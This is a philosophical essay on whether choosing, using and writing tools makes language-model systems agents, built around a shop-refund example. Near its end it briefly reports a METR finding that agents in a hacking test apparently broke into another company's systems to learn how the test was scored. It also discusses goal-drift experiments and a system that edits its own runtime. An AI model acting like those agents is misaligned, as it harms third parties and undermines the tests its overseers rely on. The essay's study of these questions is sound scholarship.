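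In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) attributes the difference between agents and other things to a special form of causation in self-maintaining systems, where norms take the place of laws. A falling stone can't break the law of gravity, but a bacterium that swims into poison has failed by its own standard. This contrast seems possible even if the laws of physics apply fully to the bacterium.

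Even if Steward is right, adding a random draw to a language model would not make it an agent. Suppose engineers replaced the usual pseudo-random generator with a truly random physical process. At temperature 1, the customer-support model that Hydari and Iqbal describe would still pass about one customer in five to a human. Whether that happened to a particular customer would now be open until the last moment, but the draw would settle it, and the draw doesn't depend on anything about that customer's case beyond the probabilities the network has already computed. Incompatibilists who believe in free will want the agent to settle the matter, and they face the same difficulty about chance in explaining how a human does so.

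Dung makes a similar point with the example of a robot that selects its movements entirely at random. It moves without help and affects its surroundings, but it isn't an agent on his account because it seeks nothing. Random choices can still help to produce an agent. Reinforcement learning systems often begin by choosing actions at random, and the game program might never have found the chest if it hadn't opened the door by chance. On Butlin's account, it became an agent gradually, as what it had learned about the door and the chest explained more of its choices.

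## Whether choosing and using tools makes a language model an agent

A random draw does nothing to make a language model an agent, but tool use seems more likely to. Suppose a customer tells a shop that her $80 boots arrived with a split sole. A model without tools can recommend a refund, which an employee then has to issue. If the developer supplies a refund tool, the model generates a call, the runtime executes it, and $80 leaves the shop's account. Many people would say that only the system with the refund tool has done something beyond talking.

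The argument behind this reaction goes as follows:

1. An agent acts on the world in pursuit of goals.
2. A language model without tools only produces text for people to read.
3. Tools let the model's output change the world directly.
4. The model chooses which tools to use.
5. Therefore, a language model with tools is an agent.

The opening definition of an agent as something that acts and has goals is close to ordinary usage, and Chai and Railton also start from a capacity to act upon the world. Direct effects on the world can establish only that something acts. The case for goals has to rest on the claim about choice, so the argument works only if choosing a tool involves pursuing a goal. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "a language model with tools" could mean the model or the whole system that contains it.

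### Effects on the world

A model can also change the world through text that people read. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that a system with no means of acting can still influence what people do by shaping their beliefs, options and priorities. If the shop's employees approve every refund the model recommends, the shop pays out as much money as it would if the model used the refund tool. Dung's concept of efficacy excludes such effects because someone else carries out the action. As Millière and Buckner report, he rates language models low on efficacy, and a refund tool would raise the rating.

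But efficacy in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. A shop manager who breaks both wrists and dictates instructions for a month is still an agent, although other people carry out everything she decides. A script that refunds all cancelled orders at midnight moves money without anyone's help, but few people would call it an agent for that reason. Some tools don't even add efficacy; a calculator, for example, only returns a number.

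Dung counts efficacy toward agency only in a system with some goal-directedness, so a tool for issuing refunds gives a model more agency only if the model was already pursuing a goal.

Tools also return results, which may matter more. If the refund fails because the customer's card has expired, the error message enters the context, and the model can generate a call for store credit instead. Reaching the same outcome by another route is a sign of goal-directedness. A system that produces one answer and stops has no opportunity to show it. Conversation offers similar opportunities, since the customer could write back that her card has expired.

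### What the choice amounts to

In one sense, the model chooses, because its output determines which tool runs. A coin flip would also count as choosing in this sense if the runtime issued a refund on heads and store credit on tails. The model's choice is evidence of a goal only if it depends on what the tools would achieve.

Experiments give some reason to doubt that a model's tool choices show agency. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, edited the descriptions of tools that competed with alternatives. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B called tools with some of the edited descriptions over ten times as often as the same tools with their original descriptions. This can still count as choice, since the model has only the descriptions to go on, and a shopper who falls for an advertisement has still made a choice. But such a large effect from wording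 suggests that the fit between tool and task sometimes has little influence on which tool the model picks.

The runtime can also influence whether a model calls a tool. In Toolformer, loosening the rule for starting a call made calls far more frequent without changing the weights.

A broader objection is that people choose the available tools, the task and the stopping rule. The limit on tools matters least, because no major account of agency requires unlimited options. A chess player, for example, can't invent new moves. The stopping rule matters mainly for interpreting the evidence. If the runtime keeps calling the model until a refund goes through, the persistence comes from the code, but an observer could easily attribute it to the model.

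The objection that the model's task comes from someone else is harder to dismiss, because the task seems to be the goal itself. Employees are also given their tasks, but they take them on because of other things they want, such as wages or the respect of their colleagues, and they can turn down a task that conflicts with those wants. The objection therefore depends on whether the model has any goal beyond the one in its prompt.

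*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that, besides the tools and the stopping rule, the runtime typically determines what counts as success, how to recover from errors and what the system remembers. The model receives this information only when the runtime puts it into text. The paper calls the boundary between model and runtime the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes's division of mind and body, but it uses the term to describe a design and makes no claim about minds. In animals, by contrast, control is spread over many layers that constantly exchange signals. For example, circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep the body upright, while others select among competing actions.

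The boundary between the model and the runtime exists regardless of how developers trained the model. Reinforcement learning can still shift some control from the runtime to the model, because a model that has learned when to search, stop or try again needs fewer rules in the runtime. Companies can also sell the model and runtime as one product, which hides the boundary from users but does not remove it.

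The model chooses very little if the shop's code fixes the order of steps in every refund and the model only fills in the amount. It chooses much more if the code offers 20 tools and lets it continue until it generates an answer. The objection therefore weakens the claim that the model is an agent more in some designs than in others. It does much less to weaken the claim that the system is an agent, because the runtime is part of the system.

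### A clerk in place of the runtime

Suppose the shop replaces the runtime with a clerk who receives a printout of whatever the model generates. When a printout names the refund tool, order 5121 and $80, he makes that refund by hand and types the confirmation into the model's context. He works so quickly that customers notice no difference.

At first, the clerk follows a rule book that tells him which keys to press for each kind of call, and he doesn't know what a refund is. The model's weights, context and output are the same as before, and the same money moves. Yet the model now only produces text for a person, so the argument from tool use no longer applies to it. On Dung's wording, the model has also lost its efficacy, because another being carries out the action.

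It would be strange if a model stopped being an agent because a clerk, using no judgement of his own, replaced the program that carried out its tool calls. The clerk contributes no more than the program did. A defender of efficacy could count him as part of the mechanism. That seems right, but then efficacy depends on whether someone else's judgement comes between the output and the effect, not on whether a program or a person carries out the call.

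Now suppose the clerk may refuse. He reads every case and turns down four refunds in 100 because he suspects fraud. The other 96 go out as before, but each now depends on his opinion that the customer deserves it. It would be natural to say that the clerk issues refunds on the model's advice.

A principle from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini helps explain the difference. According to the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, they hold that something has mental states only if no one else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. A marionette fails this test because the puppeteer's beliefs explain its every movement. The blind clerk's beliefs explain why somebody carries out the printed instructions, but not why this customer gets $80. The judging clerk's beliefs help explain both. Neither clerk's beliefs explain why the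 model generated the call, so the model passes the test with either clerk. Passing doesn't show that the model has a mind, since the principle states only a necessary condition.

A veto alone doesn't make the difference. The original runtime might have blocked all refunds above $200, but the developer would have made that decision when writing the rule, and the runtime would have applied it without considering the customer's case.

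The model's response to the clerk's refusals can also be evidence of whether it has a goal. Suppose he types that he refused because nothing proves the sole was split on arrival. If the model generates the same call again, as sometimes happened in the ReAct experiments, this is no sign of a goal. If it asks the customer for a photo or offers a replacement pair, it is at least behaving as a system with a goal would. The model's response to an error message from an ordinary runtime could provide the same evidence. Replacing the program with a person changes who is responsible for the refund, but not whether the model was pursuing a goal.

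### Whether the goals are the system's own

Barandiaran and Almendros describe tools as the "bodies" of systems built on language models. They accept that with tools, memory and planning, more of a system's behaviour originates in the system itself. They suggest that a plain model runs from its prompt to its output like a ball rolling downhill, while one with these additions can partly reshape the hill by rewriting its own input. But they deny that the extended system is an agent, because it still doesn't sustain itself or produce its own norms.

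One view distinguishes an operation, whose purpose an outsider defines, from an action, whose purpose the agent defines. When a shop uses a language model to issue an $80 refund, the refund is an operation on this view. If the model sends the money to the wrong customer, the shop loses money, but the outcome isn't bad for the model by any standard of its own.

The right tools might provide such a standard. If the system had to pay for its server out of the shop's sales and shut down when it couldn't, poor pricing would threaten its continued operation. Barandiaran and Almendros could object that the system, unlike a bacterium, still doesn't make or repair its own parts. They could also object that people imposed this dependence and can lift it at any time, but that is a weaker objection because a bacterium didn't choose to depend on sugar either. Ordinary tools such as search and refunds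 don't come close to meeting Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions, because these tools do nothing to keep the system running.

Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that their verdict depends on accepting their theory. Computational theories define mental states by their role in processing information. A model that infers from a weather forecast that someone should take an umbrella is doing the kind of thing these theories count as thinking. Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models can easily qualify as agents on such theories, but they consider this too generous because not every output of a system is an action.

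Butlin's account provides the best case for the other side. It requires a system to have learned that some outputs are worth producing for what they make possible later. Search-R1's model presumably learned to search because searching led to correct answers, just as the game program learned to open a door because of the chest behind it. In this case choosing a tool does reflect something like an aim, but the training is responsible. Four systems from earlier experiments and examples show that tools and this kind of learning can occur separately:

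| | Training rewarded later results | Training did not |
|---|---|---|
| With tools | Search-R1's model | Codex with an interpreter, in the PAL experiments |
| Without tools | The version of ReTool's model that reasoned in text alone | A model with only pretraining |

The two systems in the middle column best fit Butlin's conditions for agency, although one of them has no tools. Codex had an interpreter, but it had only learned to continue text and code.

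Toolformer is a borderline case. Its training depended on whether a tool call helped the model predict the text that followed, but only over the next five tokens, and the model learned by imitating the calls that passed this filter. One could reasonably count this as a very short-term form of instrumental learning.

Butlin turned to such systems in *The Agency in Language Agents* (2025), where a language agent is a language model with additional software that lets it interact with an environment. The obvious worry is that these agents select their outputs by sampling from a statistical model of human language, which doesn't look much like pursuing a goal. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarises his verdicts on four cases:

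- A chatbot without further training is borderline. It depends on how systematically the model can learn from examples in its context.
- A chatbot that developers have trained with human ratings qualifies, although the training rewards single replies and not whole conversations.
- The 25 characters in Smallville, a virtual town from a 2023 experiment, qualify. Software gives the model each character's biography, goals and relevant memories and asks what the character should do next. At intervals the model also draws general conclusions from the memories, and these influence later decisions.
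- Reflexion qualifies most clearly. This system evaluates its own attempts and uses the lessons in later ones.

A system ranks higher in this series the better it learns from results, regardless of how many tools it has. This learning can happen in stored text while the weights stay fixed.

### From goals to desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further than Butlin and argue that some language agents have beliefs and desires. They apply the leading theories of mind in turn. One theory requires internal representations that cause behaviour as beliefs and desires do, and the sentences in a Smallville character's memory seem to do this. Another requires the right dispositions, and a third requires that an observer can interpret the behaviour as rational. When researchers gave one character the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, she invited others and collected their suggestions. Goldstein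 and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents plausibly meet all these requirements, so a sceptic has to justify adding a further requirement.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both internal representations and dispositions to act. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. For example, a model might represent which customers are angry without having any stable tendency to act on that information.

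Butlin agrees that Smallville's characters are agents and that they represent their goals, but denies that these goals are desires. He uses a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman has a mental state that makes him turn on every radio he finds, though he sees nothing good about having them on. The state combines with his beliefs to produce behaviour, as a desire would, yet it seems to give him no reason to act. Butlin concludes that a desire needs a richer role and proposes two conditions:

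1. The system uses the goal in practical reasoning, a process that can succeed or fail at finding actions that serve the goal.
2. The system acquires and revises its goals through processes that tend to make them fit together.

Whether language models meet the first condition is an empirical question. Training may have taught them to work out what serves a goal, or only to imitate people who do. Smallville's characters don't meet the second, because their designers fixed their goals and the characters' reflections change only their memories.

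The shop's system also meets the second condition. Suppose the developer changes its instructions from keeping the cost of refunds low to keeping customers happy at any cost. The model's recommendations would probably change at once, with no sign of a conflict. An employee would also follow the new policy, but she might worry about the shop's finances because she had come to care about them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that a language agent, unlike Radioman, connects its goals to plans and to other aims. This answers the example well, but not the condition about how goals change. It is also unclear whether Butlin has found a requirement for all desires or a typical feature of human ones. A newborn's desire for milk, for example, doesn't seem to come from any process of making desires coherent.

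Whether a language model has desires matters to the argument from tool use only on some accounts of agency. Butlin's account doesn't require desires, so a tool-using system could be an agent without them. On Davidson's account, an agent has to favour some kind of action, so if the shop's system favours nothing, it doesn't issue the refund for a reason.

### Tests of goal pursuit

Researchers can test whether a system keeps to a goal without settling whether the goal is a desire. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use their abilities towards a goal they receive. They tested each model on parts of a task, such as gathering information or carrying out a plan, and used the results to estimate how well it could do on the whole task. They then compared this estimate with its actual performance. In simplified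 form, the measure is

(actual score − random score) / (estimated score − random score)

where the random score is what aimless behaviour would earn. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from blocks. Random building gives 20 cm, a model's abilities suggest 40 cm, and it builds 34 cm. Its goal-directedness is 14/20 = 0.7. A weaker model whose abilities suggest 28 cm, and which builds 28 cm, gets a 1. The figures are invented, but they show how a worse builder can be more goal-directed.

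Most of the tested models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed. The results were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that encouraged or discouraged effort had only a moderate effect. However, a model may be able to do each part of a task separately but be unable to combine them. The estimate of its ability would then be too high, and a missing ability would be mistaken for a lack of effort.

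Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its original goal over a long run. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) instructed models to pursue a goal in a simulated stock-trading job, then exposed them to competing objectives. The best system, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent. As the context grew longer, the models became more likely to repeat patterns in it, and this tendency correlated with drift, which suggests that earlier behaviour can outweigh the instructions.

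Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found that recent models largely withstood the pressure. The researchers then started some runs with a record of a weaker model that had already begun to drift. Many of the recent models continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The results also varied with the wording of the prompt.

These models were acting on a record of things they had not done. This seems to count against the idea that the goal is securely theirs, because whoever writes the context can change what they pursue. But a person who takes over a colleague's half-finished project may also continue in the wrong direction for a while. A model might also take the record as a sign that its instructions had changed, which would be a mistake about the goal rather than a failure to pursue it.

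All these experiments give the model a goal, so they can't show whether it would pursue one that nobody gave it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a hacking test had apparently broken into another company's systems mainly to find out how the test was scored.

A test also measures a model together with some runtime. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rewritten runtime roughly tripled the share of programming tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved. A researcher with only the original runtime might have concluded that the model gave up easily or lacked the ability. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that poor tools can hide a model's abilities in this way, so that a small repair brings a large, unexpected gain.

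A stricter test for the shop would swap the effects of two tools without changing their descriptions, so that "refund" issued store credit and "store credit" issued a refund. If the model were pursuing a refund for the customer, it should switch to the other tool after seeing the results. Each tool's name would no longer match its outcome, as it almost always does in ordinary use.

### What would be the agent

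Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that we can't call something an agent unless we can identify it and recognise it again. It needs a boundary, some continuity within a session, persistence between sessions, and behaviour that doesn't contradict itself. They think systems built on language models have difficulty meeting these conditions because the model keeps no record between runs, its output can vary at random, small changes in wording can alter its behaviour, and everything reaches it as text.

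Perrier and Bennett think tools help only a little with the instability of language models. Tool calls follow a schema and leave a log, which makes the system's behaviour easier to trace. But the model can still generate contradictory calls, several systems can share a tool, and a complicated tool may be hard to tell apart from the system that uses it. They believe engineers cannot remove the instability of language models without giving up much of their versatility.

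This seems too pessimistic about randomness. With greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels, a model gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, and the kernels' main drawback is that they are slower. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem, since the same customer could be given or refused a refund depending on how she phrased her request.

Whether the system has a memory depends on what counts as part of it, because a system that includes the runtime and its stored files does keep a record. Perrier and Bennett reply that stored memory is just more context and never changes the model. They are right about the model, but this doesn't show that the larger system lacks a memory.

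An agent may not need much memory. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. He clearly acts, even when he has forgotten why he entered a room. Instability is a bigger problem for commitments that last over time. If the shop's system promises a customer in September that it will hold a pair of boots until October, someone has to be able to say what made the promise and whether that entity still exists.

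The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for drawing the boundary widely in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address is partly in the notebook. More generally, they argue that we should count a process outside the head as part of a person's thinking if we would count the same process as thinking when it happened inside the head.

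On this view, Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says without checking. A file of notes that the runtime adds to the context on every run comes close to meeting these conditions. A refund program that the model calls once a week, and that 50 other shops also use, doesn't. The shop's system would therefore include its stored memory but not most of its tools, much as Otto's mind includes his notebook but not the bus he takes to the museum.

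However, Otto is already an agent before he picks up the notebook, so the argument is about extending an existing agent. It doesn't show that a model and a runtime can form an agent together if neither is one alone. That is possible, since brains consist of cells that have no wants or plans, but the case for it has to rest on what the whole system does. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that the functions outside the model include memory and the selection of actions, which are usually thought central to a mind.

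Suppose the shop wants its accounts to balance, and a rule in the runtime runs the model again until they do. The model generates one correction at a time, with no record of earlier failures. The whole system reaches the same result from many starting points, so it is goal-directed in the minimal sense, but the goal is in the rule. Now suppose another model has been trained to check the accounts and continue until they balance, and its runtime only executes calls. In this case, the goal is more plausibly in the model. An engineer could test which description fits by swapping the runtimes and seeing which system still balances the accounts.

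The boundary could also include the manager. If she sets the task and reads every proposed refund, the simplest description is that she is the agent and the system is her instrument. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. On this kind of social view, it matters how customers and staff treat the shop's system. Barandiaran and Almendros object to leaving such questions to social convention alone, and the example of the two clerks gives their objection some support. Customers would treat the shop the same way whichever clerk worked there, but only one of the clerks decides who gets a refund.

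## Whether writing its own tools is a further step toward agency

In the refund examples, a developer supplied every tool, and the model could only choose among them. Models that generate code can also create tools, as *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025) points out. Choosing a tool is weak evidence of agency by itself, because much depends on why the model chooses it. Making a tool seems to take more initiative, and two scales for AI agents rank systems that write and run their own code highest.

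### What the scales measure

Hugging Face rates a system's agency with up to three stars, according to how much the model's output controls the flow of the program. A system gets one star if the output determines which of two branches of code runs. It gets two if the output names a function to run or determines whether a loop continues. It gets three if the output can start another agentic workflow, or if the model acts by writing code and can define its own tools.

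The scale ranks what a design permits, so it can rank actual systems oddly. It would give three stars to the shop system that ran a few lines of Python to work out 18.5% of one month's sales, but only two to a system that spent a week choosing among 100 supplied tools and revising its plan after every result.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, adapted this scale and added a column for who is in control:

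| Level | People control | The system controls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Everything | Nothing |
| Router | How functions work | When they run |
| Tool call | Which functions run | How they run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions exist | Which to run, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Nothing | Everything |

The last row is for systems in which the model creates and executes new code. The new column shows how control is divided between people and a system, which Mitchell and colleagues prefer to call autonomy. They doubt that AI agents have agency, since nobody has established that these systems have beliefs and desires. They argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because more can go wrong as people hand over more control. One could accept all of this and still deny that the systems in the last row are any closer to agency in the philosophical sense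 than those in the row above.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank systems by the user's role instead. At the lowest level the user directs all the work, and at the highest the user can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Their example agent can execute code at all five levels, so writing code doesn't move a system up this scale. They separate autonomy from agency, which they say depends partly on the available tools. An agent with only a calculator that runs all day without supervision would have low agency and high autonomy.

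Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical meaning and rates systems on five dimensions of "agenticness". One dimension covers the actions available to a system, which can be a fixed set, a wider range to select from, or new combinations that it composes for unfamiliar problems. Writing its own tools would raise a system's rating on this dimension, but not necessarily on goals, memory, learning or autonomy. Bent also requires a system to have lasting effects on its environment, pursue goals and keep track of the environment's state before it counts as an agent at all.

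### The argument from writing tools

The scales don't explain why writing tools should matter for agency. An argument that does so could go like this:

1. When people supply the tools, they fix the model's action repertoire, the set of things it can do.
2. A model that writes tools extends its own repertoire.
3. Control over one's own repertoire is a mark of agency.
4. Therefore, writing tools is a step toward agency.

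The first premise fits the usual formal description of tool calling. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) defines a call as the name of a tool from a library of available tools, plus its arguments, so the model can't call a tool that isn't in the library.

A short list of tools can allow a huge number of actions. A refund tool that takes no arguments allows only one. If the model must supply one of 50,000 order numbers, the tool allows 50,000 actions, and if the model also sets an amount from $1 to $200 in whole dollars, it allows ten million. An email tool that accepts free text allows more messages than anyone could list. People who supply tools determine the kinds of action available, but often not the particular actions.

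The best support for the third premise comes from the philosopher Maud van Lier and the physicist Gorka Muñoz-Gil, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They describe an agent as a system that things can be up to. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. On their account, three factors always influence what is up to an agent:

- its accessible history, which is what this particular individual has learned and achieved;
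- its adaptive repertoire, the ways in which it can interact with its surroundings;
- its external environment.

The agent's actions change these factors in turn. A repertoire is adaptive if the environment can add to it, or if the agent can learn to use parts of it in new ways. Agents also develop new goals while pursuing their original ones. A capuchin monkey that has learned from its peers to crack open food with a stone may then try to crack all kinds of objects.

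Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this account to Coscientist, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 plans and performs chemical experiments. It has four modules: a web searcher, a documentation searcher, a Python executor and a module that operates laboratory equipment. To carry out a reaction, it might look up the reaction online, write a program to calculate the quantities, read how to use a heater-shaker and then run the experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judge that its repertoire is not adaptive, because it can only use these four modules, and that it lacks an accessible history, because its memory resets after each experiment.

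One proposal is to combine modules like Coscientist's with the memory of the Smallville characters and let the system write new modules or learn new uses for old ones. Its proponents would consider the result a potential artificial agent. They mention Voyager, which built up a library of Minecraft programs, as a possible first step toward systems that create their own modules.

Their verdict on Coscientist seems hasty if it rests on the number of modules. One of the four is a Python executor, so the system can produce a calculation that nobody supplied, which looks like using part of its repertoire in a new way. A better reason for the verdict is that Coscientist begins the next experiment with the same modules and no record of what it did with them, so it hasn't learned a new use for any of them.

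Their account therefore gives the third premise only partial support. A monkey can expand its repertoire with a stone it didn't make, so learning a new use for a supplied tool could matter as much as writing a new one. The other conditions, including the development of new goals, would still have to be met in either case.

### The interpreter as a supplied tool

A more direct objection to the second premise is that a program is only the input to a supplied tool. Wang and colleagues list `python_interpreter(program)` as a tool alongside `calculator(formula)`. A model that writes a program has therefore made one more tool call and extended nothing. Saving the program doesn't seem to change this, because the saved function is only text that the same interpreter will read later.

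A calculator interprets a very small language, in which 0.185 × 248,600 is a complete program. If writing any program were a step toward agency, the shop system would have taken that step by using its calculator.

But the same objection would imply that someone who learns the violin gains no new ability, since she only combines arm and finger movements that were always physically possible for her. We normally say that she does gain one, because we describe a musician's abilities in terms of the pieces she can play rather than the muscles she can contract.

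Describing programs involves a similar choice. Wang and colleagues note that what counts as a tool for a model that writes code depends on which actions we treat as basic. Python's built-in functions can count as tools if we assume the model starts without them; otherwise, only outside libraries or functions written for a particular task count. The shop's function for finding late deliveries lets the system do something new in one call, though it doesn't add to the programs that Python could run. The second premise is therefore true only if we count what the system can do in one call.

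A defender of the argument can also reply that an interpreter can do more than a calculator and that saved code persists and affects later behaviour, differences that don't depend on what we call a tool.

### Reach, persistence and later behaviour

Suppose the shop tests three systems with the same language model. The first has ten fixed functions and can run one per call. The second has the same ten but can combine them in a program. The third has a general Python interpreter.

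Suppose one system can call any of ten functions, one per call, while a second can write programs that combine them. If each function takes one value and returns another of the same kind, the second system can run any of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 three-step programs in a single call. The first system can carry out the same 1,000 sequences if it runs in a loop and the model passes each result to the next call. Combining functions in one program therefore mainly saves calls and tokens, and doesn't add a new kind of operation.

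The step from ten composable functions to a general interpreter can also be smaller than it looks. With unlimited memory, three instructions are enough to carry out any algorithm: add one to a stored number, subtract one, and jump to another line if the number is zero. If the ten functions include these, the second system already has a general, though very inconvenient, programming language.

How much a system can affect the world depends more on its permissions than on whether the model writes the programs. A Python interpreter in a sealed sandbox can compute almost anything, but it can't refund $80, which one of the ten fixed functions might be able to do. With internet access and the shop's passwords, an interpreter could use services that no developer had thought of connecting.

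The table adds saved code to the comparison:

| Tools | Nothing saved | Code saved |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fixed functions | Every run starts with the same ten | The runtime can store a useful call with its arguments |
| Ten composable functions | The model has to work out each combination again | A combination becomes a new function that later programs can use |
| General interpreter | The model can write any program that the sandbox permits, but then loses it | Later runs start with whatever earlier runs have built |

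In many products, a setting determines which column applies. For instance, the sandboxes in Google Cloud's *Code Execution* keep their memory for up to 14 days, and developers can change this period.

Saving code doesn't make any new program possible, because the model could always have written the same text again. It changes which programs the model is likely to run. Suppose the shop needs twelve monthly reports. The model writes a correct program 70% of the time and calls a saved function correctly 98% of the time. If it writes a new program each month, and its errors are independent, the chance that all twelve reports are right is

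0.7¹² ≈ 0.014

If it writes one program and saves it for all twelve, the chance is

0.7 × 0.98¹² ≈ 0.55

The saved program also has a 30% chance of being wrong from the start, and if it is, it will probably spoil every report. If the system wrote a new program each month, the chance that all twelve would be wrong is less than one in a million. With the saved program, a single event in September affects the system's behaviour for a year.

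This partly answers the interpreter objection, since a call to a calculator doesn't affect later runs. But the model could also change later reports without writing code, by saving a note that an empty arrival date means a lost parcel. A developer could also have written the same function and saved it in the same place, with the same effect on later runs. The model's function and the developer's would differ only in their history, so the difference can matter only on an account of agency in which history counts.

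### Four test cases

A compiler translates a program from a language that people write into instructions that a computer chip can execute. Nobody writes those instructions by hand, and some compilers can translate their own source code to produce a new version of themselves. Web browsers contain just-in-time compilers, which work while a web page's code is running. They find the parts that run most often and generate faster instructions for them, which the browser uses from then on.

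Such a compiler creates new code, executes it and changes its own later behaviour, yet nobody thinks it is an agent. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the compiler doesn't extend its repertoire, because the new instructions should give the same results as the old ones, only faster. But the defender then concedes that creating and executing code is not what matters.

Genetic programming produces new abilities. Software generates a population of random programs and scores each one on a task. It copies the better programs, changes some copies at random, swaps parts between others and scores them all again. After many generations, the best program may solve the task in a way no person had thought of. AlphaEvolve follows a similar pattern, with language models making the changes.

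In ordinary genetic programming, however, the search gives the best program it finds to the user and starts the next task with the same procedure, so only the user gains a new tool. If the software evolves a program to control a robot, the robot gains an ability that it did nothing to obtain.

The last two cases fit the second premise better. In one, the shop's model writes the late-deliveries function in September and calls it again in October. In the other, a system such as the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own runtime.

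The table applies the main accounts of agency to all four. Most entries are inferences from the accounts' conditions, because the accounts were developed with other systems in mind.

| Account | Compiler | Genetic programming | Model that saves a function | System that edits its runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | No | Yes, for the search | Yes | Yes |
| Davidson | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
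| Anscombe | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Barandiaran and Almendros | No | No | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | Yes, for the search | Disputed | Yes, with the search included |
| Butlin | No | Depends on the task | Depends on its training | Probably |
| Dung | No | Minimal | Minimal, but disputed | Minimal or more |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | No | No | Only partly | Only partly |

Saving a function changes hardly any of the verdicts on whether language models are agents. On Dennett's account, we could already predict the system's behaviour from the goals and beliefs we attribute to it. Davidson's account still requires something in the system that favours finding late deliveries, and the function's existence doesn't show that there is any such thing. Dung might rate the system slightly higher on autonomy, because more of its behaviour now comes from its own past and less from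 its designers.

Making a tool could still be better evidence of a goal than using one, because someone who makes a tool for later is acting now for a future use. We can test whether a model does this. Suppose the manager mentions that the shop will close permanently at the end of September. A model that saves functions because they will be useful should no longer save one for monthly reports. If it saves the function anyway, it is probably following an instruction or a habit from training. The *SkillsBench* experiments can't show whether models plan for future use in this way, because the researchers told the models to write the skills.

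On Kenton and colleagues' account, saved tools can even count against calling a system an agent. Suppose the suppliers change the format of their delivery records, and the old function then finds no late deliveries. A model that writes a new program every month would have the new format in its context and could adapt to it. A model that calls the saved function would receive an empty list, which is also the correct result in a month with no late deliveries. This system would adapt only if something led it to check and rewrite the function.

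Butlin's verdict on genetic programming depends on the task. If the software evolves a formula to fit a fixed set of data, a program's output never affects its next input, so its outputs have no instrumental value for it to be sensitive to. If the software evolves a program that plays a game and scores whole games, early moves survive partly because of what they lead to. But it is unclear whether selection among programs counts as learning, which Butlin requires. The case is stronger for the Darwin Gödel Machine, because it changes its code in response to failures on whole programming tasks, much as Reflexion draws lessons from its attempts.

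The Darwin Gödel Machine also comes closest to the kind of system Barandiaran and Almendros have in mind. The rule for its archive requires each version to keep the ability to edit code, which could produce the next version. This resembles the requirement that an organism keep itself going. But the researchers wrote the rule and could delete it, and nothing the system does keeps its computers running. In van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's terms, the system has an adaptive repertoire and arguably a history. But it works on a benchmark people chose and develops no goals of its own.

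Editing the runtime weakens the objection, raised earlier about supplied tools, that people's code determines so much of what the system does. If the system has rewritten its procedures for retrying and for choosing an answer, its persistence no longer comes only from a developer's loop. But people still supply the scoring that determines which rewritten procedures are kept.

These cases also cast doubt on the third premise. Control over one's repertoire isn't necessary for agency, since the chess player is an agent but can't invent new moves. It isn't sufficient either, because a script that downloaded a random new function every night would extend its own repertoire without pursuing any goal. Extending a repertoire is a sign of agency only when a system does it because the new ability would serve a goal, so the argument from writing tools depends on evidence of goals, just as the argument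 from choosing tools did.

### Whether coding products are "fully autonomous"

Commercial systems now routinely write and run code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes Google's Jules, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cognition's Devin as sending software projects large numbers of pull requests, or proposed code changes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Read literally, their table puts all four systems in that category because they create and execute new code.

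*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) goes further and uses the word "agency". It describes a coding system that compiles, runs and tests its code, and tries again after an error, where a user once had to prompt each step. According to the paper, this is at the core of what gives the language model "its own agency". The system can also install other software its code needs, and so modify the environment it works in. These are real changes in what the products do. Removing the prompts between steps reduces the user's involvement, which is autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense, but it doesn't show that the model has acquired a goal.

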